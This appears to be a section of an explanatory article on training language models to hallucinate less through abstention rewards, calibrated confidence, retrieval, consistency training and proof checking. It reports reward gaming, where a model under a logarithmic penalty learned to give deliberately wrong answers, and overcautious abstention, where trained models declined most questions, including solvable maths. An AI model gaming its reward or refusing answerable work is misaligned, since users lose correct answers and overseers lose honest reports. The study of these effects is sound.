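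The method also needs a reliable grader. When a simple rule-based program graded the answers instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. A cruder approach, fine-tuning models to say "I don't know" to questions they had failed, didn't transfer well to other subjects. A Llama model trained this way on factual questions declined to answer 91% of school mathematics problems, most of which it could solve before.

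### Rewarding honest confidence

An abstention only tells the user that the model's confidence was below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained models to state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

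The model's best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its probability accurately. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of *q* = *p*. That reward is *p*², which increases with *p*. A model that gives answers it knows to be wrong and states zero confidence gets a reward of 0.

If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared error, a model can score higher by answering wrong on purpose. When an honest attempt has a 25% chance of being correct, it scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. In a toy prediction task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy. This didn't happen on ordinary questions.

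The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with RLCR and, for comparison, with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, accuracy was almost the same (62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning), but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with ordinary reinforcement learning. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the gap was 21 points with RLCR, 46 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 40 before either kind of training. After ordinary reinforcement learning, answers the model gave with 80% to 90% confidence on these six sets were right only about 30% of the time.

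A gap of 21 points is still large, and the improvement varies between models. For the newer Qwen 3 8B, RLCR reduced the gap on HotpotQA only from 36 points to 23. The trained models' confidence could also be inconsistent. On unfamiliar material, their confidence in incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, although RLCR brought the total closer to 100%.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model abstain whenever its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. They first stated the threshold in each training prompt, but this had little effect, and the model often refused to answer even when mistakes carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence and used a program to withhold answers below the threshold. To train for every threshold at once, they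 averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This gives a reward of 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues use the same reward.

Their model had only 4 billion parameters. On a difficult mathematics test, withholding low-confidence answers improved its ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. This comparison favours the small model, which had trained on mathematics. But on SimpleQA, which it had not specially trained for, its calibration was about as good as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. So even a small model can usefully estimate its own reliability. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) has since reported a way to train models to apply a threshold stated in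 the prompt without a separate program.

### Looking up the answer

Abstention prevents a false statement but leaves the user without an answer. Retrieval can provide an answer. A program searches a collection of documents or the web for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's context, so the model can take a rare fact from the passages instead of relying on what it stored in training. This addresses hallucinations that occur because a fact was missing from the training text or because the model failed to store it.

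The TruthRL experiments included each model with and without retrieved documents. These are again averages over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Source of answers | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | memory | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | documents | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | memory | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
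| Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL | memory | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL | documents | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With documents, Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but Llama gave as many wrong answers as without them, because it abstained less. The effect was worst on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Documents raised Llama's right answers there from 10.5% to 12.5% and its wrong answers from 64.7% to 73.0%. A passage on the right subject probably makes a question look answerable even when the passage lacks the necessary detail. Retrieval worked much better after the model had learned to abstain, since most of the new right answers then replaced abstentions.

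Models can learn to detect when the documents they are given are inadequate. To train a model with RLCR, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so the model had to lower its confidence when evidence was missing.

These are small models with a fixed collection of documents. Stronger models with live web search make fewer errors, but 30% to 38% of their claims still failed in the HalluHard tests. The source may be wrong, like the guidebook with the wrong opening year. And a search can't find a birthday that nobody has published, so the model still has to be able to abstain.

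Retrieval should help small models most with obscure facts, because they can store the fewest of them, but larger models seem to make better use of documents. In the Qwen comparison, before the extra training, the model with 32 billion parameters answered 56% of questions correctly and the one with 3 billion answered 45% correctly. Some of that difference may come from facts stored in the larger model rather than from better use of the documents.

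### Training for answers that fit together

The training methods so far score each response separately, so a model can contradict itself between conversations without any direct penalty. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should also score groups of related responses. For example, a pair of answers might score 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they conflict. Developers would have to combine this score with one for accuracy, because a model that gave the same empty reply to every question would never contradict itself.

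Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, developed a method of this kind for facts:

1. The model writes a statement, then other statements that follow from it or contradict it.
2. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
3. A program finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false without breaking the logical relations between them.
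4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

One of their examples starts with the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom. Suppose the model gives this statement a 60% probability of being true. It gives 20% to an implication, that the UK is famous for country music, and 90% to a contradictory statement, that country music originated in the United States. If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, so the combined score is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the first is false, the best labels for the other two give a score of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The program therefore labels the first statement false, even though the model initially gave it a 60% probability.

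On a test of true and false claims, this procedure raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 71.7% to 83.5% without any human labels. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 77.5%. However, training on the model's initial statements alone, with no implications or contradictions, reached 80.0%, and the gap between that and the full method was within the variation between runs. Llama 2 is also an old model, and judging a claim is easier than producing an answer.

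The method relies on the model being right about most of the statements it considers probable. If a model has learned a misconception along with its implications, the most probable consistent set of statements may be the false one. There is usually more than one way to remove a contradiction, and one of them reduced accuracy in the forecasting experiment described earlier.

In a different setting, *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its description of its own behaviour predicts what it does. If a model states that it refuses a certain kind of request and then complies with one, training can remove the inconsistency either by making the model refuse or by making the stated rule more permissive.

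Consistency can be a useful training signal for large models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that obey simple logical rules and that a model can predict from one another. Researchers used such labels, and no human ones, to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, although it did worse on mathematics and code. The comparison measured general quality, not hallucination. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) adds that predicting each label from all the others only approximates how well the whole set fits together, but takes less computation than measuring it directly.

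### Where a checker exists

Mathematics has a much stricter filter. Lean is a programming language in which people can write proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. An AI system can therefore make many failed attempts without getting an invalid proof accepted.

This has made long, reliable arguments possible. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are to solve. It came with a proof checked in Lean, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, answering a question about the difficulty of algebraic calculations that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with Lean versions, according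 to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). So a system that generates text one token at a time can produce a long argument without contradicting itself.

The proof checker Lean accepts a result only if it follows from the axioms. This is a stricter test than consistency, since a false theorem could be consistent with the other statements in a faulty proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, but they don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof.

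Most factual claims have no such checker, because they don't follow from axioms. To check the year a bridge opened, someone has to consult a record, which may be missing or wrong. A program can partly check some claims, for example by looking up a software package in a public registry or a reference in a library catalogue. It's harder for a program to determine whether a real paper supports the claim that cites it. In HalluHard, citing a real source for a claim it doesn't support was the most common kind of error when models had web search.

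### Are these methods a form of scaling?

A defender of scaling can reply that developers now use growing amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for reasoning before each answer. Checking a second answer and searching for documents also use compute. On this view, contrasting these methods with scaling is misleading, and an argument about pretraining leaves out much of what developers scale.

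This is a fair description of how companies build assistants, but it combines changes in the amount of training with changes in what the training rewards. The TruthRL experiment varied the reward while keeping the model and the training questions the same. Changing the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 reduced Llama's wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5%. More training with the original reward would probably not have had this effect, because under that reward the model quickly almost stopped abstaining.

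More compute also hasn't eliminated every kind of hallucination. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models named software packages that don't exist. The rates ranged from 3.63% of package names for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% in 2024. Several of the newer models are small or mid-sized, so these results don't show how the largest ones would do. Although GPT-5.4-mini invented the highest share of package names, it had the lowest share of responses containing an invented package because it refused 31.5% of the prompts.

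Pres and colleagues accept that consistency might emerge from ordinary training at a large enough scale. They say this would mainly require regularities in the process that generates the data, a sufficiently expressive model, and training data that cover enough cases. They doubt that the last condition will be met, because developers have already used most of the easily obtained text. Synthetic data might fill some of the gaps, so the shortage of text doesn't prove that the condition can't be met.

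People disagree about whether scaling can eliminate hallucination partly because they define "scaling" differently. If it means any improvement that uses more compute, rewarding guesses and rewarding abstentions both count, even though they have opposite effects on hallucination. If it means adding parameters, data and training compute while keeping the same objective, the methods in this section don't count. Model size still affects how well these methods work. After the same abstention training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had about the same error rate as the 3-billion-parameter one but left half as many questions unanswered.
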